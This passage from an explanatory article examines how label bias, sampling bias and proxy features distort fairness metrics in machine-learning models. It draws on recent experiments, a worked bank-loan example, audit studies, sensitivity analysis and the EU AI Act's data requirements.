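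To add label bias, the researchers moved the cut-off to 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people. To add sampling bias, they kept every Black person, 80% of the white people who scored at least 0.5 and 20% of the other white people. By the odds formula, this sampling multiplies white people's odds of being positive by four, which raises the share of white people who are positive from 54% to about 82%.

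They trained a logistic regression on each of four versions of the data: clean, with label bias, with sampling bias, and with both. Then they computed six metrics:

- the demographic parity gap
- the same comparison expressed as a ratio, known as disparate impact
- the gap in true positive rates
- the gap in false positive rates
- the gap in average residuals, meaning prediction minus label
- normalised mutual information, which measures how much the predictions reveal about race

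The experiment had two runs. One used only white people and assigned race at random, so the two groups were truly alike. All six metrics showed the least bias on the clean version of the data, and all except the residuals showed the most on the version with both label bias and sampling bias. Most metrics reacted about equally to the two biases, so a developer could have used them to detect a problem but not to tell which bias caused it.

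The other run used the original data, in which 54% of one group and 12% of the other were positive. Every metric showed a large gap on the clean version, and most barely changed when Hinnefeld and Mammo added label bias. They concluded that developers need outside knowledge of the true base rates to interpret any of these metrics. A developer normally has no clean version of the data for comparison.

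The experiment is weaker evidence about the models themselves. The test data came from the same damaged versions as the training data, so the metrics that use labels compared predictions with wrong labels. The original scores also came from an earlier model, which may have been biased. The researchers recognised only two kinds of bias, so they counted the Berkeley admissions gap as sampling bias, reasoning that gender influenced which departments people applied to.

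### Removing people and flipping labels

Later researchers left the test data unchanged. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) made eight comparisons between groups using seven data sets, one of which they used for two comparisons. In some experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data at random. In others they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label stood for something that benefits the person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The models did not receive group membership as an input.

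The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points on clean test data, averaged over ten runs. The last column is an AUC that measures how well the other features predict group membership. It is the probability that a model trained to guess the group gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Clean | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for group |
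|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
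| Skin tumour, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two comparisons and significantly narrowed it in one. Flipping all the group's positive labels significantly widened it in six. In the chest X-rays, removing all the women widened the gap from 1 point to 6, and flipping all their positive labels widened it to 48. With the flipped labels, the model found 3% of the disease in women and 52% in men.

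The equal opportunity gap alone can be misleading. For reoffending, it was slightly smaller with every label flipped than with clean data. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model correctly identified fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. A support vector classifier, another standard type of model, identified none of them in either group, so its gap was zero.

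Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data. But their evidence covers only random removal, the mildest form of sampling bias, and not selection on the outcome.

Some of the groups were also small to begin with. Non-white people made up 11% of the employment data, so the original model had already learned mostly from white people, and removing the non-white people's records could not change much. The result does not show what would happen if a developer collected many more records of non-white people. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion.

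Observations of existing models can seem to contradict these results because the groups differ in more than size. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a model's performance across age groups in three chest X-ray collections, including the one that Ceccon and colleagues used. The model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were underrepresented in the training data. But age can also affect what a disease looks like and how common it is. Only an experiment that adds or removes patients of one age can separate the effect of their numbers from these differences.

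### How proxy features spread the damage

The last column of the table helps explain why flipped labels did much more harm in some data sets than in others. The earlier formula for a model without group membership gives a learned probability of p(1 − fq), where f is the share of positives flipped and q is the mislabelled group's share of people with the same features.

A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, so q is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. Flipping every positive label for women to negative therefore makes the model almost never predict disease in women, while its predictions for men stay about the same.

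When group membership is harder to predict from the features, the flipped labels lower the predicted probabilities for both groups, and the drop is larger when the mislabelled group makes up more of the data. If race could not be predicted at all from the employment data, q would be 0.11 for everyone, and flipping every positive label of non-white people would lower all the probabilities by only 11%. Race was almost as hard to predict in the reoffending data, but the groups were much closer in size, so the flipped labels ruined the predictions for both.

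Ceccon and colleagues tested the role of proxies by removing features one at a time, starting with those most closely related to the group. As the group became harder to guess, flipped labels widened the equal opportunity gap less. The change was larger for income and gender, where the proxies had been strong, than for employment and race. This is better evidence than comparing data sets, which differ in many other ways. However, removing a feature also removes information about the outcome, so a weaker model may explain part of the change.

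Medical images show a similar pattern. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment with eleven pairings of an image collection and a group. The researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and tested the resulting models on clean data. Models could guess the group more easily in some pairings than in others, with AUCs ranging from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in one collection of chest X-rays. Accuracy fell significantly only in pairings where this AUC was above 0.9.

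A drop too small to be significant can still matter. Ceccon and colleagues flipped only 20% of the labels for skin photographs, where the AUC was 0.89, and found a significant increase in the equal opportunity gap. They defined the skin groups differently and measured true positive rates rather than accuracy. Mislabelling positive cases directly affects true positive rates, whereas many correctly classified negative cases can keep accuracy high.

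### Leaving out a group with bad labels

If a group's labels are wrong, a model might treat that group better when trained without its records. Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and compared models trained with and without the group. Leaving the group out narrowed the equal opportunity gap in six of the eight comparisons.

Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The improvement was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status, where it was 13 points, but that gap had also narrowed when the labels were correct. The results therefore suggest that leaving the group out often did no worse, but they only weakly support the claim that it did better.

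A model trained without data from one group applies what it learned from everyone else to that group. This works if the same features lead to the same outcome in both groups, but the model can't learn from its training data whether they do. With clean labels, removing women from the income data widened the gap from 8 points to 21.

### Selection that depends on the outcome

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested stronger kinds of selection in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They used records of 649 pupils taking Portuguese and of about 7,000 students in each of two Open University courses, one in science and one in social science. The models predicted who would pass, using inputs that included the student's sex. Male students served as the disadvantaged group, and the pass rates of male and female students differed by less than 6 percentage points in every data set.

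| Planted bias | What the researchers did to the training data | What the formulas predict |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Removed male students at random | No change except lower precision |
| Self-selection | Removed male students, mostly those with low marks | Male students' odds of passing look too high |
| Malicious selection | Removed male students who passed and female students who failed | Male students' odds look too low and female students' too high |
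| Label bias | Subtracted marks from male students before applying the pass mark | Male students' probability of passing looks too low |

Self-selection could arise if men with weak qualifications were less likely to apply for something than equally weak women.

Random selection had almost no effect on the two large data sets. It slightly reduced accuracy on the pupils' data, partly because removing boys left fewer records and partly because girls passed somewhat more often.

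The other two kinds of selection, self-selection and malicious selection, did surprisingly little harm to models trained on the large data sets with all 17 features, and malicious selection mattered only at extreme levels. The researchers then dropped the features that recorded students' online activity and coursework, leaving nine weaker ones. With only those nine, the models relied more on the student's sex, and both kinds of selection harmed them. In the much smaller pupils' data, self-selection also made the models less fair, as did malicious selection above a certain level.

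The odds formula explains this pattern. Suppose malicious selection removes half of the men who pass and half of the women who fail. This halves men's odds of passing and doubles women's. If a man and a woman each have a 50% chance of passing, the model learns 33% for him and 67% for her, and predicts that only she will pass. If each has a 95% chance, the model learns 90% and 97%, and predicts that both will pass. Strong features put more students' chances near 0% or 100%, so the selection changes fewer predictions.

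Label bias did much more damage to accuracy and to fairness between groups. In the social science course, overall accuracy hardly changed because only 12% of students were men, but the measures that compared men with women became much worse.

This planted label bias differs from random flipping. Suppose marks run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10. Taking two marks from every boy fails a boy with 11 but not one with 15. The wrong labels therefore cluster near the pass mark, and a boy whose features predict a high mark is less likely to be wrongly failed. Under random flipping, he would be as likely to lose his pass as any other boy who passed. The straight-line formula assumes random flipping, so it describes this experiment only roughly.

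How much the effects of label bias and selection bias differ depends partly on the scales the researchers chose. Removing half of a group does not add the same amount of bias as subtracting a quarter of the possible marks. A fairer comparison would match the two on something a developer could see, such as the group's recorded pass rate. Flipped labels still did more harm in the earlier bank example, where each fault turned a true probability of 0.5 into 0.30.

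Legast and colleagues also found cases where leaving out the disadvantaged group helped. When self-selection had harmed models that used weak features, models trained only on female students were at least as fair and accurate overall as models trained on clean data. This did not work for the small data sets on pupils. It also depended on men and women being alike, which is why the researchers chose these data.

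### How damaged test data distort the metrics

Legast and colleagues tested every model on clean test data and on test data with the same added bias as the training data. They used accuracy, the demographic parity gap, a combined measure of equalized odds, and two measures that concern individuals rather than groups. Consistency measures whether people with similar features receive the same prediction, and the generalized entropy index measures how unevenly the benefits of correct and favourable predictions are spread.

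Label bias did not affect the demographic parity gap or consistency, because neither uses labels, but it distorted the other three measures. Suppose 50 of 100 minority borrowers repay, but clerks record 20 of those 50 as defaulters, while the majority's records are correct. One model predicts every true outcome, and another predicts every recorded one.

| | Model that predicts the truth | Model that copies the records |
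|---|---|---|
| Minority accuracy on recorded labels | 80% | 100% |
| Minority accuracy on true labels | 100% | 80% |
| Minority true positive rate on true labels | 100% | 60% |

On the recorded labels, the copying model makes no errors for either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. The truthful model appears to approve 20 of 70 minority defaulters, a false positive rate of 29%, compared with zero for the majority. A developer who relied on these labels would choose the wrong model.

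Selection distorted all five measures, though never by as much as the worst label bias. It affected the demographic parity gap most. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, half of each group pass, and a model predicts every result correctly, so its demographic parity gap is zero. If malicious selection removes half of the men who pass and half of the women who fail, 25 of the remaining 75 men and 50 of the remaining 75 women pass. The same model now has a gap of 33 points, even though its predictions are all still correct.

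Favier and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose two groups have equal base rates, and selection removes positives more often than negatives from one group but doesn't affect the other. Even a model that returns everyone's true probability will then have a demographic parity gap on the selected data, unless the features don't predict the outcome within the affected group. Adjusting the model to close the gap will make it unfair in the population. Conversely, self-selection can hide a real disadvantage by overrepresenting people in the disadvantaged group who deserve a positive prediction.

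Legast and colleagues looked for patterns that would let a developer work out the result on clean data from the result on biased data, but did not find enough to do so reliably.

Wrong labels in the validation data, which developers use to tune a model before testing it, can also change the model's decisions. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They then set a single cut-off for all images that gave a 10% false positive rate on the validation data.

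The largest group, images from the manufacturer Hologic, made up 89% of the total. With clean data, the model found 91.5% of the dense cases in this group. After the researchers damaged the group's training labels, the model still found 89.8% if the validation labels were clean, but only 51.8% if those labels were damaged too.

The flipped labels had lowered the model's scores, but dense images still tended to score higher than others. With clean validation labels, the cut-off could drop to match the lower scores, but when the validation labels were damaged too, many truly dense images counted as false positives, and the cut-off had to rise to bring the false positive rate back to 10%.

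Clean validation labels helped much less when the damage affected a small group. For Fujifilm scanners, which produced under 3% of the images, the true positive rate fell from 92% to 75% even with clean validation labels. The other images largely determined the cut-off, so it did not adjust to Fujifilm's lower scores. A separate cut-off for each manufacturer might have prevented much of this loss.

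Stanley and colleagues also divided the images into three groups at random, so that no model could tell the groups apart, and mislabelled one group. True positive rates then fell by about the same amount in all three, to about 83% with damaged validation labels, so the gap between groups stayed close to zero.

### Whether the starting data were clean

All these experiments depend on the original data being correct. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data. Their reoffending labels have all the problems of arrest records, and software extracted their chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. Their results therefore show the effect of adding bias to data that may already be biased. The 36-point gap for unmarried people in the "clean" income data could reflect a real difference, an existing fault in the data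 or both.

Legast and colleagues avoided three popular data sets that other researchers have criticised, including the income and reoffending data, and chose ones where both groups had similar outcomes. But similar outcomes do not prove that the labels are fair. If girls had learned more than boys but teachers had marked them more harshly, both groups could still pass at similar rates. The researchers acknowledge that real data may contain some bias, but argue that they can still measure the effect of moving from one version of the data to another.

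This is a reasonable defence for studying how a bias works, but it limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Choosing groups with nearly equal outcomes removes the situation in which Hinnefeld and Mammo found metrics hardest to interpret. None of the experiments adds a confounder or creates selective labels. Some of the data sets are also small. In the credit data, for example, the equal opportunity gap before any bias was added was 7 points, with a standard deviation of 13.

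Most of these studies also reduce the label to a yes or no. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) added errors to a more complicated label, the outline of an object in an image. In one experiment they shrank the outlines of women's faces but not men's. Developers usually evaluate such models with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If a true outline covers 100 pixels and both the label and the prediction cover the same 80 of them, the prediction's Dice score is 1 against the label but 0.89 against the true outline.

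Parikh and colleagues also planted more realistic label bias by using mistakes that real annotators had made. In a collection of 2,394 skin images that several people had outlined, some more loosely than others, they assigned the looser outlines to images of darker skin. They also examined a collection with only one outline per image and added no bias to it. They note that a difference between skin tones in that collection cannot be attributed to label error alone.

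## Finding out which bias produced a gap

A researcher who deliberately adds a bias to a data set can compare the result with the original, but a developer with real records has only one version and has to work backwards from the gap to its cause.

Suppose a bank holds files on 1,000 majority speakers (group A), 500 of whom repaid, and 1,000 minority speakers (group B), 300 of whom repaid. Group A's files are complete and correct. Group B's files could have come about in at least three ways:

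- Wrong labels: 500 of the 1,000 minority borrowers repaid, but clerks entered 200 of them as defaulters.
- Missing files: the bank lent to 1,400 minority speakers and 700 repaid, but 400 of the repayers' files never reached head office.
- A real difference: the bank lent to 1,000 minority speakers and 300 repaid.

A model that predicts every recorded outcome correctly approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so its demographic parity gap is 0.2 in all three cases. Every other metric that uses only group, recorded outcome and prediction is also the same across them. To tell the cases apart, the bank needs information from outside these files or assumptions about how the errors arose.

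### Evidence that breaks the tie

The bank could ask someone it trusts to check a random 100 of group B's 700 recorded defaulters against their payment histories. If clerks mislabelled 200 repayers as defaulters, the reviewer should find about 29 of them, and usually between 20 and 37. If files are missing or the difference is real, the reviewer should find none. With 200 wrong labels, checking just ten files would find at least one about 97% of the time.

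Finding no errors in 100 recorded defaults would give the bank 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all the recorded defaults are wrong. That is at most 21 people, so wrong labels could explain no more than about two points of the 20-point gap.

The bank needs a different check for missing files, because it can't learn about them by rechecking the files that arrived. It could count the loans in its branches' own ledgers. If it found 1,400 loans to minority speakers, it would know that 400 files were missing, but not whether those borrowers had repaid. The true repayment rate would be 21% if all 400 had defaulted and 50% if all had repaid. The bank would have to trace some of these borrowers to estimate the true rate.

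If neither check finds a fault, the most likely remaining explanation is a real difference between the groups. The bank could then look for its source, for example by using the weighted comparison described earlier to test whether region accounts for it.

Real gaps often have several causes, and these checks can estimate how much each contributes. If the recheck finds 14 repayers instead of 29, about 100 labels are wrong. The true repayment rate is then about 40%, and wrong labels account for half of the gap.

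The model's scores can also give a hint about which bias produced the gap. When clerks flip 40% of repayers at random, the flip-rate formula turns a true probability p into 0.6p, so no member of group B can score above 0.6. Lost files multiply the odds of repayment by 3/7, but someone certain to repay still scores 1.

| | Wrong labels | Missing files | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate in group B | 50% | 50% | 30% |
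| Repayers found among 100 recorded defaulters | About 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside count of group B | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Score of a certain repayer in group B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling of 0.6 depends on how the clerks make mistakes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, write the recorded probability as the true probability times (1 − γ), where γ is the share of positives that go unrecorded among people in the same group with the same features. The group has a single ceiling only if γ is constant within it. If clerks misread only the files of doubtful borrowers, the most reliable repayers keep their correct labels and still score close to 1.

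The test also requires some borrowers whose features make repayment almost certain. The model must know or be able to guess their group, and have enough data to learn accurate probabilities. Even if every label is correct, the ceiling can be low because the bank's features predict repayment less well for minority speakers. A low ceiling is therefore a reason to recheck the labels, and a high one is only weak evidence that they are correct.

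### Different causes behind the same data

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, make a more general argument about medical images. They describe three kinds of difference between groups that can affect a data set:

- Prevalence disparity: the disease is more common in one group's records.
- Presentation disparity: the same disease looks different in the two groups.
- Annotation disparity: doctors or software label the two groups by different criteria.

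In all three kinds of disparity, traces of group membership in the image help to predict the recorded label, so an accurate model learns to use them. Whether it should use them depends on where the disparity came from. For each kind, Jones and colleagues give a pair of medical examples, one fair and one unfair, that nobody could distinguish using the data alone.

In the fair example of a prevalence disparity, a model predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Older people are more likely to have the disease, and this will still be true when hospitals use the model, so the model should take signs of age into account. In the unfair example, a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin. The data include only patients who could get to a dermatology clinic, and access differs by race. Unequal access can make the recorded disease rates differ between races, and a model that learned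 this difference would make mistakes in a population with equal access.

Suppose that in both data sets 40% of one group and 20% of the other have the disease. The two tables would be identical, although one records a real difference and the other contains sampling bias. The bank likewise has to determine whether its gap comes from a real difference or from missing files.

Jones and colleagues conclude that for any training set, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. A metric or repair that suits one model would be wrong for the other. They make a partial exception for fields in which data sets share a known structure and only a few faults are plausible. In those fields, statistical tests might be enough to identify the fault.

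To decide whether a disparity is fair, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting where hospitals might use the model and asking whether the disparity would remain. That takes medical knowledge and sometimes ethical judgement. But their argument applies only to the data already collected. A survey of people who never reached the clinic could distinguish the skin example from a real difference in disease.

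### Rechecked samples and outside counts

Rechecking the files won't reveal the errors if the second clerk misreads the same handwriting. The bank should recheck files from both groups, and recorded repayers as well as defaulters, because some mistakes may have favoured the borrower.

The bank needs a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, but borderline cases are more useful for finding out whether reviewers hold two groups to different standards. Bakalar and colleagues, whose team at Facebook had experts recheck some of its reviewers' decisions, point out that most posts are easy to judge. "Happy birthday!" is clearly not harassment, so a group that posts many such messages will have a low rate of wrongly flagged posts even if reviewers treat its borderline posts harshly.

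This is one reason they estimated reviewers' thresholds instead of comparing error rates. Their statistical model assumes that the evidence in harmless posts follows one bell curve and the evidence in harmful posts another. It gives wrong thresholds if posts fall into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and ambiguous clusters.

An outside count also depends on the choice of target population. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, point out that there can be reasons to define this population more broadly than the people the model will be used on. Suppose a firm has turned down women for so long that they no longer apply. Its hiring may look fair when compared with its own applicants, but not when compared with everyone who applies for similar jobs. Whether women are missing from the firm's records depends on which comparison the analyst chooses, and a more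 accurate count cannot settle that choice.

### Audit studies with randomised group markers

An audit study creates data in which a real difference between the groups is very unlikely. Researchers invent job applicants, randomly assign each one an age or another group marker, apply to real vacancies and record which ones employers call back. Random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, and the researchers track every application, so none are missing from the data. A gap larger than chance would produce must come from how employers respond to the marker.

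*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues) uses data from an audit of age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm automating this decision might. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for young applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means the model favours the young.

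They then tried to remove the employers' bias from the labels. They used a model to estimate how likely each applicant would be to get a callback if young and if older. They used these estimates to look for the labels that age had most probably decided, then changed some young applicants' callbacks to rejections and an equal number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until both groups had the same callback rate.

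Testing on the repaired labels changed the result for a common fix, which is to delete rejected older applicants from the training data until callback rates are equal. When the researchers used the employers' original labels to test a random forest trained this way, it appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points. On the repaired labels, the same method favoured young applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5 points.

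The disagreement grew when the researchers made the data more like an ordinary applicant pool. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, so they removed résumés until 90% of the young applicants and only 10% of the older ones spoke it. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and young applicants by 27 points on the repaired labels.

The gap in callbacks is strong evidence of discrimination because the researchers assigned ages to the applicants at random. The models' results on repaired labels are weaker evidence, because random assignment does not show which individual decisions were unfair, and another way of choosing which labels to change could give different figures. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how good any applicant was. A callback is an employer's choice, and equal callback rates do not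 guarantee that employers called back the right people.

Audits are also limited in what they can measure. Researchers can change the age on a résumé, but they can't randomly assign a patient's sex before taking a chest X-ray. An audit of many employers measures discrimination across that market, which may be more or less than the discrimination in a particular firm's records.

### The Data Bias Profile

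Rechecks and audits cost money, so a measure that needed only the existing data would be useful. Ceccon and colleagues propose three such measures, which together make up a Data Bias Profile. In the formulas below, a is the advantaged group and d the disadvantaged one:

RD = share of the data from a − share of the data from d

SD = ½ × [xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a) + AUC(a) − AUC(d)]

sAUC = the AUC of a model that guesses the group from the other features

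The representation difference (RD) is meant to detect underrepresentation. The separation difference (SD) is meant to detect label bias, on the assumption that wrong labels make positives and negatives in the disadvantaged group harder to separate. AUC(a) is the probability that a model scores a random positive from group a higher than a random negative from the same group. xAUC(a, d) compares a positive from group a with a negative from group d. Ceccon and colleagues had already used another measure, sAUC, for the strength of proxies.

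To test the profile, they planted one bias at a time in the data sets from their earlier experiments, this time damaging the test data as well. Each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed fairly stable under the others. The one clear exception was that SD barely moved when they flipped labels in the reoffending data. Removing nearly all of a group also made SD and sAUC unstable.

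These tests show that a measure can rise when someone adds a bias to a data set. But a developer sees only one value and has to guess what caused it. In the bank example, RD is 0 in all three cases because each group has 1,000 files, even when 400 of group B's files are missing.

SD doesn't identify the cause of a gap either. Suppose the bank's features reveal a borrower's language but nothing else that helps predict repayment. The model scores everyone in group A at 0.5 and everyone in group B at 0.3. Every repayer in group A then outranks every defaulter in group B, while no repayer in group B outranks a defaulter in group A. The first difference in the formula is 1 and the second is 0, so SD is 0.5 whether labels are wrong, files are missing or the difference is real.

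SD works as intended when the features perfectly reveal both language and true repayment. It is then 0 if files are missing or the difference is real, and about 0.07 if clerks mislabelled 200 repayers. Most data sets fall between these extremes.

SD can also miss label bias entirely. Suppose the model cannot tell the groups apart, and the groups are alike except that a share m of group d's recorded negatives are really positive. Let θ be the chance that a true positive outranks a true negative. Then AUC(a) and xAUC(d, a) both equal θ, while AUC(d) and xAUC(a, d) both equal (1 − m)θ + m/2. The two differences in the formula cancel, so SD is 0 however many labels are wrong. This may partly explain why SD hardly moved in the reoffending data, where race was hard to guess, but it cannot be the whole reason, because SD rose in the employment data, where race was about equally hard to guess.

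| Measure | Fault it is meant to detect | What else can produce a high value |
|---|---|---|
| RD | Too few records from the disadvantaged group | The group is small in the target population |
| SD | Wrong labels in the disadvantaged group | Base rates really differ, or the features predict less well for that group |
| sAUC | Proxies for group membership | The groups really differ, as men's and women's chests do on an X-ray |

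Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a prototype. They give no thresholds for when a value is too high, and they accept that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that differ. The profile is more useful for comparing data sets or deciding what to recheck than for identifying the cause of a gap.

### Sensitivity analysis when no outside evidence exists

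When nobody can recheck the labels or count the missing people, an analyst can still work out how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. In a common form of it, which epidemiologists call quantitative bias analysis, the analyst chooses plausible error rates, corrects the result for them and reports how it changes.

The simplest version for the bank assumes that clerks mislabelled a share f of group B's repayers and made no other mistakes. The true number of repayers is then the 300 recorded divided by 1 − f.

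| Share of repayers mislabelled | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate in group B | 30% | 33% | 37.5% | 43% | 50% |
| Remaining gap with group A, in points | 20 | 17 | 12.5 | 7 | 0 |

Wrong labels can explain the whole gap only if clerks mislabelled 40% of the repayers. If the bank has good reason to think that clerks never mislabel more than 10% of repayers, at least 17 points of the gap must have another cause.

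Error rates are harder to correct than base rates because the result depends on which people are mislabeled. Suppose the bank's model approves 210 of the 300 recorded repayers in group B and 200 of the 700 recorded defaulters, but 200 of the recorded defaulters really repaid. The model might have approved all, some or none of these mislabeled repayers.

| Hidden repayers approved | True positive rate | False positive rate |
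|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 40% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 12% |
| All 200 | 82% | 0% |

The rates on the recorded labels are 70% and 29%. If the true positive rate in group A is 70%, the real equal opportunity gap could range from 28 points in favour of group A to 12 points in favour of group B.

Fogliato and colleagues derive general limits of this kind. Let p be the recorded share of positives in the group, q the share of the group that is both recorded as positive and predicted positive, and α the share that is really positive but recorded as negative. The true positive rate must lie between

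q / (p + α) and (q + α) / (p + α).

For group B, p is 0.3, q is 0.21 and α is 0.2, which gives the 42% and 82% in the table.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores, which estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. A common reply was that such differences are a side effect of different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if both groups really reoffended equally often and police had failed to catch some of the white reoffenders.

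For the groups' reoffending rates to be equal, 12% of the white defendants would have to be reoffenders whom the police missed. Under this assumption, most ways of dividing the missed reoffenders between high and low scores made the gaps in error rates larger than in the recorded data, and no division made both error rates equal across the groups.

The calculation assumes that police catch every Black reoffender and never arrest innocent people. The researchers call these assumptions implausible but use them to keep the mathematics simple. The 12% can also stand for the difference between the share of white reoffenders whom police miss and the share of Black reoffenders whom they miss. The analysis cannot show how many people escaped arrest, but it weakens the argument that unequal rearrest rates alone explain the gaps.

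Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a causal diagram of the suspected bias and sets a limit on its size, such as 5% wrong labels or 5% of people missing. A program then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness metric that are consistent with the data, the diagram and the limit. It needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model's features.

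Extra assumptions narrow the range. If all the wrong labels are repayers recorded as defaulters, and the errors are unrelated to the prediction among repayers in the same group, the true positive rate on recorded labels equals the rate on correct labels. In the bank example, the model would approve 70% of the hidden repayers, the same share as for other repayers, which is the middle row of the table. But if clerks mostly mislabel borrowers who look risky, the model will approve fewer than 70% of the hidden repayers, and the rate on recorded labels will be too high. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise running the analysis with few assumptions first, then adding more to see which ones the result depends on.

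They also looked for three problems in widely used fairness data sets. By their assessment, 69% use a questionable stand-in for the true outcome, 85% have selection bias, and in 85% the organisation's own policies affect the outcome. For example, a bank's interest rate can make a loan harder to repay. About three fifths of the data sets have all three problems, including the student data that Legast and colleagues used. These judgements depend on what the data are used for. School marks may accurately record performance in a course but be a poor measure of who deserves admission to a university.

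Even small errors can leave a fairness metric almost uninformative. In one test, Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on census income data to satisfy equalized odds. With at most 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing, the upper limit on the true equalized odds gap reached the largest value possible. This can happen partly because a group may have few positives. If only 5% of a group is labeled positive, wrong labels for 5% of its members could account for every positive in the data.

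Across the data sets, the demographic parity gap was the most robust metric, partly because it doesn't use labels. The gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that are correct was among the least robust. But robustness is no reason to prefer a metric, because an accurate demographic parity gap may not measure what someone cares about.

These limits describe the worst case, in which errors fall on exactly the people who would change the metric most. Clerks rarely make mistakes in that pattern. A wide range means the data alone can't establish that the model is fair, but it isn't evidence that the model is unfair.

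### Whether anyone can verify a causal diagram

Bakalar and colleagues object that methods based on causal diagrams are very sensitive to the diagram's structure, which in most cases "cannot be empirically verified". Two analysts who draw different diagrams from the same data may recommend opposite repairs, and neither can prove the other wrong. They would still calculate the same value for a group metric, which doesn't depend on the diagram.

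Jones and colleagues reply that every method relies on causal assumptions, whether or not anyone draws them in a diagram. A developer who computes the equal opportunity gap on recorded labels assumes that those labels are accurate enough. A developer who requires equal approval rates in the bank example assumes that the model should not reproduce the 20-point difference. The Facebook team's own method depends on its experts applying the rules correctly. Drawing such assumptions makes them easier to criticise.

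The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that diagrams are reliable. A detailed diagram can contain many more assumptions than a simple comparison, and an analyst who writes down a false assumption still gets the wrong answer.

A better defence is that competing diagrams often predict different results from a new measurement. Counts of 300 repayers and 700 defaulters are consistent with both wrong labels and missing files. But if 100 of the defaulters are rechecked, the wrong-label diagram predicts that about 29 will turn out to be repayers, while the missing-file diagram predicts none. Finding none would rule out the wrong-label diagram as an explanation of the gap, but it wouldn't prove the missing-file diagram, because the gap may have a cause nobody thought of.

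The objection still holds when no such measurement is possible. Nobody can recheck an offence that left no witness or record, or find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan they never received. In those cases an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to compare several diagrams, and should report a range if they give different answers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to examine data for possible biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Ceccon and colleagues, who quote this requirement, point out that the rules do not specify how to do this or how much evidence is enough.

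These duties have not yet started. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems, without changing the data governance requirements. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and mainly bought the EU time.

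Ceccon and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually use Data Bias Profiles to document their compliance. A profile would give the bank a useful record of how the two groups differ in its files. It would not show that 400 other files never arrived, so the bank would still need to count its loans.

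## Choosing a repair for the training data

Suppose the bank has rechecked its labels and counted its loans, and now knows why its files show repayment by 500 of 1,000 majority speakers but only 300 of 1,000 minority speakers. Several standard repairs would close this 20-point gap whatever caused it, but none of them corrects individual predictions under every cause.

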